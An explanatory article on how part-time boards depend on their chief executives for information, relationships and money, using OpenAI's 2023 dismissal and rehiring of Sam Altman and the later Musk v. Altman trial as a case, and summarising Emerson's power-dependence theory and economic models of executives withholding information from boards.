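# Boards' dependence on the chief executive for information, relationships and fundraising

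## Part-time charitable boards and the board OpenAI had in 2023

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a corporation. In most large organisations, its members work part-time, meet a few times a year and have careers elsewhere, while a full-time chief executive runs daily operations. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but it also learns most of what it knows about the organisation from that person, often meets staff, investors and donors through them, and may rely on them to raise money. Scholars of companies and charities have long studied the gap between a board's legal powers and what it can do in practice. The gap drew wide public attention in November 2023, when the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back.

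### What a board does

Delaware law, under which OpenAI and a large share of American companies operate, puts a corporation's affairs under the direction of its board. In practice directors delegate nearly everything to management, which hires and directs staff, negotiates contracts, builds and sells the product, and prepares the papers that directors read before they meet. The directors choose the chief executive, set his or her pay, approve budgets and large transactions, and can vote to remove the chief executive. Writers on governance usually divide the board's work into monitoring (checking the chief executive and overruling him or her if necessary) and advising.

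Directors hold this authority only as a group. A director acting alone cannot give an employee an order or sign a contract for the organisation, so a director with a concern has to persuade a majority of the others.

An independent director does not work for the organisation and has no material financial tie to it. American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, on the theory that directors who do not depend on the chief executive for their living will judge the chief executive more freely. The definition does not cover friendship or how much a director knows about the business.

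A charity has no shareholders to hold its board to account. A company's shareholders elect its directors and can vote them out, sue on the company's behalf, or sell their shares. In many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors, and the main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who has thousands of other charities to watch. A charity's directors owe their loyalty to its stated mission, and it may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Its directors also have no share price to consult. Directors of a listed company can use the price, though it is noisy, to see each day how people who do not report to the chief executive value the company.

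Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, a membership body for American directors, found that in the late 2010s a seat on a listed company's board took an average of just under 250 hours a year, including preparation and travel, or about five hours a week. Annual surveys by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart have generally found that the boards of the largest American companies meet about eight times a year. A chief executive who works fifty hours a week puts in about ten times as many hours as each of these directors, who are well paid for their time. Charity directors are usually unpaid, and many of their boards meet only every two months or every quarter.

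### OpenAI's nonprofit and its six directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no commercial arm. By 2017, its founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave $38 million over several years, wanted control. The others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. The for-profit subsidiary followed in 2019 and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, has been "governed and controlled by the nonprofit" ever since.

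OpenAI, Inc. was thus a nonprofit parent: a charity that controls a commercial company and whose directors owe their duty to the charity's mission. The mission here is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Investors in the subsidiary could earn returns up to a cap, but they had no vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 and had no seat. In November 2023 final authority over a business with more than 700 employees, and one of the fastest-growing consumer products on record, lay with these six people:

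| Director | Position at OpenAI | Main work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Investor in many start-ups |
| Greg Brockman | President, and chair of the board | None |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director | Technology entrepreneur; part-time researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute |
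| Helen Toner | Independent director | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |

OpenAI described the last three as independent, but that label needs some care because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, gave customers access to OpenAI's models.

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine members, six of whom did not work for the company. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because his investments in other AI companies might conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. Nobody had replaced them by November, which left six directors, three of them independent. Removing a chief executive now took four votes, so the independent directors could no longer do it without at least one executive who worked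 under him, and in November Sutskever voted with them.

The main dates are these:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March to July 2023:** Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd leave the board.
- **17 November 2023:** D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns as president the same day.
- **21 November 2023:** OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return, under a new board of Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and D'Angelo.
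- **8 March 2024:** Altman regains his board seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join with him.
- **5 August 2024:** Musk sues Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes its recapitalisation, a conversion of the subsidiary into a company with ordinary shares.
- **27 April to 18 May 2026:** *Musk v. Altman* goes to trial in Oakland, California, and Musk loses.
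- **July 2026:** David Vélez and Robin Vince join the board.
- **9 September 2026:** Paul Christiano joins, which brings the board to the eleven members it has in December 2026.

The recapitalisation left the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally in charge of the company. The subsidiary is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. By OpenAI's figures, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the deal closed, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the Group despite its minority stake because it has special voting rights, under which it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

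The board's membership has changed more than the principle behind it. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo still has a seat (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). He now serves with Altman, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the financier Adebayo Ogunlesi, and Vélez, Vince and Christiano, who joined in 2026. Vélez runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointment with a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement,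 he will recuse himself at the centre from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI.

Altman is now the only one of the eleven who works for the company, compared with three of six in 2023, so by that measure the board is far more independent than the one that dismissed him. It is still part-time, and several of its members run large organisations of their own. Nine of the eleven also vote on the board of the company, which the Foundation is supposed to hold to its mission. Inside Philanthropy reports that this overlap worries AI watchdog groups. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Both sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The committee reviews models and can require fixes or delays before a release. The Foundation has begun to hire its own staff, including a chief financial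 officer, but in June 2026 it was still looking for an executive director.

### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

Much of what outsiders know about the 2023 board comes from its members, and a good part of that comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk argued that his $38 million had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. He said that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken that trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. Altman's dismissal was used as evidence about how the charity had treated its mission, but was not itself at issue.

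Some of that evidence came from live witnesses, who testified under oath and faced questions from both sides in front of the jury. Some came from recorded depositions, which are also sworn, but which lawyers take before the trial, normally within seven hours, and then play in excerpts they choose. Federal rules allow this when, for example, the witness lives more than 100 miles from the courthouse. The other side can insist on adding passages that fairness requires, but jurors still see edited testimony. The exhibits included emails, messages and other documents, among them Brockman's personal journal, which Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) mentions as part of what jurors heard about over three weeks. Messages from November 2023 are free of the hindsight that affects testimony from the spring of 2026, but they were selected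 by lawyers trying to win the case.

Few of the people with first-hand knowledge were neutral. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to hurt a rival. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion, according to Local News Matters, or up to $150 billion, payable to OpenAI's own nonprofit, according to Michigan Public. Altman and Brockman were defending their jobs and reputations, and Microsoft was defending its investment. Jurors also heard from Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats when Altman returned. Neither was a party to the case or stood to collect damages, but both had a much-criticised decision to defend. Their sworn accounts deserve considerable weight where a document from the time supports them or Altman's side concedes the point, but less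 where they rest on one person's memory of a private conversation.

The verdict helps very little here. The nine jurors took less than two hours and, according to Daily Journal, never got past the first question, which was about timing. FindLaw explains that a claim for breach of charitable trust expires after three years and one for unjust enrichment after two, so the case depended on when Musk had learned of the alleged conduct. He said 2022, but OpenAI offered evidence that he knew by 2021. Swift and Miller (2026) report in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jurors found he had known before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued.

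The jury's one finding concerns what Musk, a former donor, knew more than two years before the board dismissed Altman. The jurors did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust or whether Altman had misled his directors. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* records that they also did not reach the question of Microsoft's role or OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away its staff.

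Both sides have since claimed more than the verdict established. In an interview with The American Lawyer (2026), defence counsel said that the evidence had shown the claims to be without merit as well as late, and that "the jury agreed". The jury may well have thought the claims lacked merit, but the verdict form does not record such a finding. Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality". In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), he wrote that Altman and Brockman had beyond question enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", though no court has found that they did.

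The jury was also only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict immediately and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so an appeal would have to challenge the judge's own ruling. Musk said at once that he would appeal. If he won, the claims about his donations would be revived, but a court could decide them all without ruling on what Altman told his board.

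## What it means for a board to depend on its chief executive

Even a board of only independent directors may depend on its chief executive for most of what it knows. Sharpe (2013), in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, argues that the American push for independent boards has made boards more dependent on chief executives, partly because outside directors know less about a company than inside directors do. Judging this claim first requires a definition of dependence.

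### Emerson's definition

A sociologist supplied the usual definition. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person simply has. Someone who dominates one person may take orders from another, so it means little to call anybody powerful without adding over whom. Power, he argued, belongs to a relation between two parties, who may be people or groups, and it comes from what each needs from the other. On his definition, the dependence of A on B:

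- rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B can help or hinder, or in plainer words with how much A wants them;
- falls with the availability of those goals to A outside the relation with B.

Dependence also varies with how hard the alternatives are to obtain. Employees depend less on their employer if they could easily take another job than if they would have to move house for it. Under Emerson's definition, dependence rises with how much someone wants something and falls with how available it is elsewhere. Emerson did not specify exactly how the two combine, so nobody can use the definition to calculate a score for a board.

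He then defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. With C for the chief executive and B for the board, this gives two equations:

- P(C over B) = D(B on C)
- P(B over C) = D(C on B)

The board's right to dismiss the chief executive makes her depend on the board, because she wants to keep her job. It doesn't make the board less dependent on her, because it doesn't give the directors another source of information or funds. A board can therefore have full legal authority and still be the weaker party.

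Emerson held that two parties who depend strongly and equally on each other can still exert a great deal of control over each other. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Effective Board Chair–Executive Director Relationships* describes a friendly version of this among charities, where chairs in high-trust relationships felt no need to assert their authority, and chairs and executives influenced each other.

Power in this sense is a potential, visible only when one party demands something that the other resists. Ten years of harmonious meetings are therefore poor evidence that a board could manage without its chief executive, because it may never have had to try.

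### A working test

Directors can gauge their position with one question: what could the board still obtain next month if the chief executive stopped cooperating today?

The question covers only whether other sources are available. Emerson's definition of dependence also includes how much a party wants what the other provides, and he listed losing interest as one way for the weaker side to become less dependent. By that measure, directors who stop caring whether the accounts are right depend less on the chief executive, but they also do their job worse. It makes more sense to hold the board's interest fixed at the level its duty requires.

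For information, the test is to list what the board would still receive without the chief executive. The outside auditor would presumably answer the board's questions, the organisation's lawyer might, and department heads could provide sales reports, customer complaints and budgets. A source counts only to the extent that it doesn't depend on the chief executive, and Sharpe notes that chief executives choose or heavily influence many of the outside professionals who are supposed to inform boards. Helen Toner testified that OpenAI routinely left its directors uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). A board considering dismissal has the added difficulty that it may want answers before the chief executive learns that anyone is asking.

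A board depends less on its chief executive for relationships if key people would take a director's call and speak frankly. These people might include a deputy who could run the organization for six months, the largest donor or investor, and the engineers or doctors whose departure would hurt most. Having their phone numbers is little evidence that they would speak frankly, because people who have met the directors only once a year, with the chief executive at the table, have no particular reason to trust them with their careers.

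A board's financial dependence on its chief executive can be partly calculated. Imagine a charity that spends $500,000 a month and holds $1.5 million in reserve. Donors loyal to the cause give $200,000 a month, and donors loyal to the chief executive give the other $300,000. If her donors stop giving, the reserve lasts five months, which may be long enough to hire a successor and visit the donors who left. With a reserve of $300,000, the board would have one month. Resource dependence theory applies the same reasoning to whole organisations, holding that whoever controls the money an organisation needs gains power over it.

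### Ignorance, deception, deference and capture

In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) describe the directors of today's listed companies as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". These are separate problems, and a board can have any of them without depending much on its chief executive.

Dependence is different from ignorance. A board that depends wholly on its chief executive may still be very well informed, if the chief executive tells it everything. A board can also be ignorant without being dependent, because it has half a dozen good sources and never consults them. Dependence makes deception by the chief executive harder to catch, but directors can also get a false picture from someone who has told no lies. Sharpe points to commitment bias, the tendency of people who have embarked on a course to overvalue whatever supports it, and the chief executive decides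 what goes into the board's papers. Economists have built formal models of why even a clear-sighted chief executive might withhold information.

Directors defer when they could ask or act but choose not to. Wells Fargo, an American bank, is a well-known example. Its employees moved customers' money into accounts that the customers had not agreed to, and Nili (2022), in *Board Gatekeepers*, reports a regulator's finding that the board had known about false sales figures for eleven years before the scandal broke in 2016. The bank's guidelines gave specific powers to its lead independent director, an outsider meant to counterbalance the chief executive. The Federal Reserve wrote to him that he did not appear to have led his colleagues in pressing management, even after he knew how serious the problems were. Nili separates the willingness to act from the power to act, and Wells Fargo's lead director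 seems to have lacked the willingness. In a sample of 900 listed companies, Nili found many lead directors and independent chairs short of one or the other.

Tyco is harder to classify. Its directors knew in 2001 about a programme of loans to executives but did not look at the terms or check whether the chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, had repaid his. Sharpe calls this a failure to digest information. But loan terms are not very hard to digest, and she also writes that the board blindly trusted Kozlowski, which sounds more like deference.

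Dependence can turn into deference over time. Emerson described a process he called cost reduction, in which weaker parties adjust their values until giving way no longer hurts. He stressed that this need not make the relationship more equal. Directors who have gradually stopped wanting anything the chief executive would refuse will believe they simply agree with her.

Informational capture is a board's loss of independent judgment because management selects and frames what it sees. It is the subject of Nili and Kastiel (2017), in *Captured Boards*. LexBlog's *How Independent Are Independent Directors* (2017) summarises the four causes that they identify:

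- Outside directors usually have no direct access to company information and rely on management for it.
- They often receive more material than they have the means to analyse in time.
- Most of them lack knowledge of the particular company or industry, which can take years on the board to acquire.
- Poor information encourages groupthink and other biases, which deepen the reliance on management.

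Dependence on the chief executive for information is one cause of capture, but does not always lead to it. A director with plenty of time and long experience of the industry may see through a one-sided briefing even when nobody else will brief her. Capture also does not cover dependence for relationships and money, so a board could read its papers with an independent mind and still lose its donors if it acted on what it read.

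As one remedy, Nili and Kastiel discuss the "super director", who wins a board seat with an activist investor's backing and can share the work of the investor's analysts with the other directors. But most companies never attract an activist, and such directors leave after a few years and take their knowledge with them. Nili and Kastiel prefer a "board suite", a permanent office that works for the board. Where the office gets its information affects how much it would reduce the board's dependence on management. In LexBlog's summary, its staff request information from management, check that it is complete and condense it, which would help directors understand what they receive. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Paper Explores Use of "Super Directors" to Improve Board Access to Information* (2017) describes an office that collects data independently, which would give directors their own source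 of information.

### Three invented boards

Suppose the chief executive of a housing charity would answer any question truthfully, but her board never asks. Her finance director and department heads would answer just as freely. The board members are ignorant, and probably deferential, but they hardly depend on her, because they could inform themselves with an afternoon of phone calls. If the staff would talk to them only with her permission, the board would depend on her heavily, though nobody would have reason to notice as long as she stayed honest.

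A board's dependence on its chief executive has to be assessed separately for each subject. Suppose the chief executive of a software company overstates the cash in the bank by $2 million. The directors chose the auditor themselves and meet him without her, and he finds the gap when he checks the bank statements. Although she has deceived them for a few months, they do not depend on her for the cash figure, because the auditor gives them another way to check it. They may well depend on her for things he does not examine, such as whether the best engineers are about to leave or what she has promised a business partner.

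The chief executive of a hospital sends her board 500 accurate pages, withholding nothing, the night before it votes on a merger. At two minutes a page, they would take almost seventeen hours to read. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) cites a practitioner study in which directors of large companies receive about 600 pages before a meeting and spend three to four hours on them, or roughly 20 seconds a page. Experience, expertise and the money to hire advisers help directors cope, but Shapira and colleagues argue that even experts reach a limit, and that overload makes it easier for managers to hide damaging facts. In a 2024 survey they cite, 57% of directors had trouble recognising the key messages in their papers, and 42% complained that managers were not upfront enough about bad news.

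By the working test, the hospital's directors look barely dependent, because if the chief executive stopped cooperating that night, they would still have the 500 pages and a month to read them. But they vote in the morning, so they have to rely on her summary, which is informational capture. A majority could end it by postponing the vote, unless the other hospital's offer expires at noon. A month is a reasonable default for the test, but an urgent decision calls for a shorter period.

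### The argument and its weak points

The worry about dependent boards comes down to a short argument:

1. The board may dismiss the chief executive.
2. Using that power well requires knowledge, allies and money.
3. All three reach the board mainly through the chief executive.
4. So the power is weakest when the board most needs it.

A board that gets everything through its chief executive is in difficulty only if she supplies less, or something different, once her job is at risk. She has a motive to do so because the facts the board needs are now about her. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* observes that nominally independent directors often depend on management for information about management's own performance. But a worried chief executive might instead share more in the hope of regaining the directors' support.

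A board's power to dismiss its chief executive may be only formal. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) describes how founders whom investors regard as critical to a company's success bargain for shares with extra votes when it goes public, and warns that even powerful shareholders may not want to confront such a person. A founder who can outvote everyone else can replace the directors, who would be weak even with perfect information. The first premise is then false, and dependence has little to do with the problem. If shareholders hold back because they think nobody else could do the job, the problem is dependence on the chief executive's talent, which the argument leaves out. The objection applies less to a charity that has no shareholders and whose directors choose their own successors. OpenAI's board, for example, needed four votes to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023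 and got them.

One can also argue that a board doesn't need to know much to dismiss a chief executive well. Directors who catch her in one serious lie may reasonably decide that they can no longer oversee her, without finding out what else she has hidden. That seems right about the decision itself, and it limits how much knowledge the second premise can require. But the argument is weaker for the weeks afterwards, when staff, lenders and donors want reasons and someone has to meet the payroll.

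The claim that information, relationships and funds all come mainly through the chief executive is the easiest of the three premises to challenge, because it is a claim of fact and boards differ. *The power‐structure model of non‐profit governance* lists access to information, expertise and good relationships with key stakeholders among the sources of a board's power over management. *Fitting in as an outsider* (2021), which draws on a sample of 230 American nonprofit healthcare organisations, emphasises the role of outside directors in bringing in resources. If the chair is also the largest donor, the chief executive depends on the board for money. Boards can also get information from other staff without much effort. *Enhancing Nonprofit Governance through Better Information Flow to Directors* recommends that charities consider having the heads of their main functions report directly to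 the board at least once a year and discuss the reports with it, preferably without the chief executive present. A board that could arrange this but never has seems to be deferring to the chief executive more than depending on them.

Even a well-connected chair can miss serious problems, though. Howard Schultz had run Starbucks before he stepped down as chief executive in 2000 and stayed on as chairman, so he probably knew the company better than most chairs know theirs. He later admitted that he had missed its strategic mistakes, and Sharpe quotes him as saying, "I should have known more."

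### How the three dependences reinforce one another

Emerson gives the example of a lender, A, who is the only source of capital for a community of home builders. Each builder deals with the lender, and the network is "connected only at A". A chief executive can be in a similar position, where the directors, staff and donors all know her but hardly know one another.

Suppose a director of such an organisation hears a serious complaint about the chief executive. To check it he needs staff who will talk to him, but he has never met them without her, so his lack of relationships with staff limits what he can find out. The board dismisses her anyway, on partial evidence. Donors ask why, and the directors cannot give a full answer, partly because they do not have one and partly because they promised their one witness confidentiality. The chief executive is the person the donors know, so they call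 her and hear her version. Some suspend their gifts. Staff who might have supported the board now worry about their salaries and ask for her return, and the board has less money to pay for the investigation that might have justified its decision.

A single tie can also ease all three shortages, since a donor who knows a director well may keep giving during a dispute and pass on what she hears from staff. Emerson expected people in the builders' position to be "ready" for new ties, and he thought that such networks tend to close up as their members find one another. Part-time directors have little time to form these ties, and those who try may be excluded socially. Shapira and colleagues cite research by James Westphal and Poonam Khanna, who found that directors who bring in governance reforms and ask tough questions are not invited to informal meetings.

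## Why a chief executive may withhold information from an independent board

An honest chief executive who values her directors' advice may still do best to tell them nothing. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) models this problem, and later economists have extended or disputed its model. Directors who know what she knows give better advice, but they also have more reason to overrule her. If she cares enough about keeping control, she withholds the information. The owners may then be better off with a friendly board, one that monitors her less intensively than a fully independent board would. The finding was awkward because Congress and the American stock exchanges had just responded to corporate scandals by giving independent directors a larger role.

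### The players and the order of moves

The model has owners, a chief executive, and a board that acts as one person. The company has to choose one project, and choosing well requires knowledge from both the chief executive and the directors. The chief executive learns from her daily work which set of projects is worth considering. The directors can use their outside experience to find the best project in a set, but they have time to study only one set, so they find nothing useful unless they know which set to study.

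A hospital's chief executive may know, for example, that the main decision this year is how large to make a new emergency department. A director who has built several could suggest the right size if somebody told him about the decision.

The best project is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Owners lose the square of the distance between that number and the project chosen, so a miss of 0.2 costs them four times as much as a miss of 0.1. Four other quantities drive the result:

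- g is the chief executive's bias. If the best project for the owners is 0.60 and g is 0.05, she would choose 0.55.
- b is her private benefit from keeping control of the decision. She may simply enjoy control, or fear that staff and future employers will think less of her without it. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in 2002 that a formal vote to overrule a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him.
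- I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1. The cost to directors of taking over the decision with probability π is π²/(2I), so the same level of interference costs a board with an I of 0.5 twice as much as a board with an I of 1.
- c is the chance that only the chief executive knows which set of projects matters.

The variable I measures willingness to interfere, which differs from independence as the stock exchanges define it. A director with no tie to the company could have a low I because he hates confrontation.

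Events then run in this order:

1. The owners hire the chief executive and choose a board with a given I.
2. The chief executive learns which set of projects matters. With probability 1 − c the board learns it too. Otherwise she decides whether to tell the directors.
3. The board studies the projects and decides how hard to try to take over the decision, which fixes π.
4. With probability π the board imposes its own choice. Otherwise it gives advice and she chooses.

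### What she gains and loses by telling

If the directors know nothing, their advice is worthless and the chief executive is left with the full uncertainty about the best project. Its variance, V0, is 1/12, or about 0.083. Informed advice reduces this to a smaller figure, V1. It does not reach zero, because the directors know about her bias and are tempted to shade their advice to offset it, and she knows that they are tempted. She can therefore believe only a rough statement, such as that the best project lies in the upper half. Adams and Ferreira take the mathematics from Crawford and Sobel's 1982 work on "cheap talk", or messages that cost nothing to send. The number of ranges that the advice can credibly distinguish, N, is the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/g), and

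V1 = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3.

Telling the board also makes it more likely to interfere. Informed directors who take over can pick exactly the right project, which removes both the remaining uncertainty and the effect of the chief executive's bias, for a gain of V1 + g². Uninformed directors who take over can only pick the midpoint, 0.5, which removes the effect of the bias, for a gain of g². The probability that a board interferes is proportional to its gain, so it is I(V1 + g²) if the board is informed and I × g² if it is not. The difference, p = I × V1, is the extra chance of losing control that the chief executive accepts by telling the board.

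She tells the board if

V0 − V1 + p(V1 − b) ≥ 0.

V0 − V1 is the value of better advice. The term p × V1 is a small consolation, since if the board is going to take over she would rather it knew what it was doing. The cost is p × b, the extra chance of losing control multiplied by what control is worth to her. Solving for I gives the most independent board that she will inform:

I' = (V0 − V1) / (V1(b − V1)).

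If b is larger than V1, the chief executive tells everything to a board whose independence is at or below I' and nothing to a more independent board. If b is no larger than V1, she tells everything to any board.

### The numbers for a small bias

If g = 0.05, the expression for N is about 2.7, so the advice can distinguish three ranges, roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The top range is the widest because the directors want to pull her choice upwards, so she discounts high recommendations. V1 is about 0.016, which means that even this guarded advice removes about four-fifths of her uncertainty.

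With b = 8, I' is about 0.53. Two boards that differ only slightly get opposite treatment:

| | Board with I = 0.5 | Board with I = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of better advice | 0.0674 | 0.0674 |
| Extra chance that the board takes over | 0.80% | 0.96% |
| Value to her of a better-informed takeover | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Expected loss of control benefits | 0.0637 | 0.0764 |
| Net gain from telling (rounded) | +0.004 | −0.009 |
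| Her decision | Tells the board | Keeps silent |

If she cares less about control (b = 5), the threshold rises to about 0.85 and she informs both boards. If b is below about 4.25, she would inform even a fully independent board.

In this example, b has to be 8, far more than the 0.067 that advice is worth, because directors hardly ever take over. Even a fully independent and informed board does so less than 2% of the time. This follows from the scale Adams and Ferreira chose for the cost of interfering, which they did not fit to any company. If that cost were a fiftieth as large, a b of about 0.18 would give the same threshold. The example therefore shows the direction of each quantity's effect, but 0.53 should not be read as a measurement.

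### When owners prefer a friendlier board

Owners free to choose any board would want one that is fully independent and fully informed, and they can have it if the chief executive does not care too much about control. Otherwise they must choose between a friendlier board, with its independence set exactly at I', to which she tells everything, and a fully independent board to which she tells nothing.

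In the example with b = 8, if only the chief executive knows which set of projects matters, the owners' expected loss is about 0.086 with the fully independent board and about 0.018 with the friendlier one. If the directors would have known anyway, the loss is smaller with the independent board, but only by about 0.0002. The friendlier board is therefore better for the owners overall if c, the probability that only the chief executive knows, is above roughly 0.24%, or about one decision in 420.

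Adams and Ferreira also find that independence need not fall steadily as b rises. The best board is fully independent at first, then gradually friendlier. Once the chief executive values control so much that getting her to share information would mean giving up too much independence, the owners may stop trying and return to a fully independent board. This reversal happens only when c is low, because at a high c the chief executive is usually the only one with the information, and the owners need her to share it. In the example, the reversal disappears once c passes about 0.5%.

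Adams and Ferreira's other answer is to separate the board's advisory and monitoring roles. Several European countries have a two-tier system in which a supervisory board monitors management. If one body advises and another monitors, the chief executive can speak freely to her advisers without giving her monitors information they could use against her. Owners can then make the monitors more independent without losing the benefit of advice. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee partly separates the roles within a single American or British board. However, a single board reaches the owners' ideal result more often than a two-tier system, so they would let owners choose between the two.

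Separating advisers from monitors works only if the advisers keep what they hear confidential. This is difficult for an audit committee, because its members sit with the other directors at every full board meeting. The monitors would also need their own sources of information, because a chief executive who gets no advice from them has little reason to tell them anything.

### Other insiders, and directors who find out for themselves

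Adams and Ferreira leave out the other executives, who often know much of what the chief executive knows. Raheja (2005), in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*, puts some of them on the board and lets the outside directors choose the next chief executive. Ambitious insiders then have a reason to reveal what they know about weak projects. Adding insiders increases competition for the job, and therefore candour, but also gives insiders more votes on which project to choose. This works only if at least one executive wants the top job and believes that the outsiders will be able to award it. A charity whose only executive director is the chief executive has no such person on its board.

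In Harris and Raviv's *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005), a draft of an article published in 2008, outside directors also have useful knowledge, but they must work to apply it to the company. Insiders want the company to be larger than is best for its owners. When outsiders make the decision, insiders report only a range that contains the answer, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's model they report nothing. The stronger the insiders' bias, the wider the ranges, until the reports contain no information.

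If the insiders' bias is small compared with what they know, an uninformed board in this model should let them decide. If the insiders' private information is equally likely to place the right answer anywhere along a line of length 1, its standard deviation is about 0.29. Uninformed outsiders should then delegate when the insiders' bias is below 0.29 and decide for themselves when it is above, even though they will be guessing. Owners therefore do best with insiders in control when the insiders' knowledge matters far more than anything else, and with outsiders in control when the bias is the larger problem.

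Adding outside directors does not necessarily produce a better-informed board, because each one works less hard in the hope that a colleague will do the reading. Harris and Raviv find cases in which owners would prefer the outsiders to learn nothing, because informed outsiders keep decisions that they should leave to the insiders.

A chief executive can also give the board poor-quality information instead of withholding it. Song and Thakor, in *Information control, career concerns, and corporate governance* (2006), model a chief executive who proposes projects and controls how precise the board's information about them is. Concern for her own career sometimes leads her to make it less precise. She also sometimes prefers less able directors, but only during economic booms, so Song and Thakor expect governance to be weakest then.

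### Boards with a bias of their own

In *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016), "friendly" directors share some of the chief executive's taste for large investments, whereas Adams and Ferreira's are only reluctant to take over. An antagonistic board prefers smaller investments than the owners do. If the directors fail to discover the facts themselves, they ask the chief executive, who answers truthfully only if her bias is close enough to theirs. How large the gap can be depends on how accurate her information is. If it is right 75% of the time, the gap can be at most 0.25, on a scale where the right investment is either 0 or 1.

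Suppose the chief executive's bias is 0.35. An unbiased board learns nothing from her, while a board with a bias of 0.10 learns the truth but invests slightly too much. If the directors cannot do their own research, the owners should prefer the biased board. Once her bias exceeds 0.5, a board with a bias close enough to hers to learn the truth would distort investment by more than the information is worth, so the owners should choose an unbiased board.

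When directors can do their own research, a board that distrusts its chief executive works harder to find things out. Baldenius and colleagues therefore conclude that owners should lean towards a friendly board if the chief executive is well informed, and towards an antagonistic one if she is not. They also find that a board that can bind itself in advance, for instance to a short menu of investments from which the chief executive must choose, can get the truth from someone who would otherwise mislead it. When boards have this power, they find, the best board is never a friendly one.

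*Biased Boards*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three economists, cites OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive as "an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship". The example illustrates what they mean by "antagonistic" but does not test the model, which does not include dismissals.

*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Adams and Ferreira. In most earlier models, the chief executive already has the information and the board has to get it from her. In this one, nobody has it yet, and on novel projects she decides how to collect it, perhaps by choosing who investigates a possible takeover. She can't hide the result, but she can design a test that a bad project will pass.

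Suppose new projects are worth anything from −$100 million to +$100 million, with every value equally likely, and the chief executive wants to pursue all those worth more than −$60 million. She designs a study that labels all of these "promising". Their average value is +$20 million, so a board that approves anything with a positive expected value will approve every one, including those that lose $50 million. A slightly cautious board that requires an average of $10 million will do the same. But if the board requires an average of $50 million, she has to redesign the study so that only projects worth more than zero are labelled promising, which is what the owners want.

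The very cautious board does harm on routine projects, whose value everyone can see, because it turns down anything worth less than $50 million, including many projects that the owners would like. Gregor and Michaeli conclude that the best board is either neutral or very cautious, and never one that shares the chief executive's enthusiasm. Which of the two is better depends on how common novel projects are and how strongly the chief executive wants to expand.

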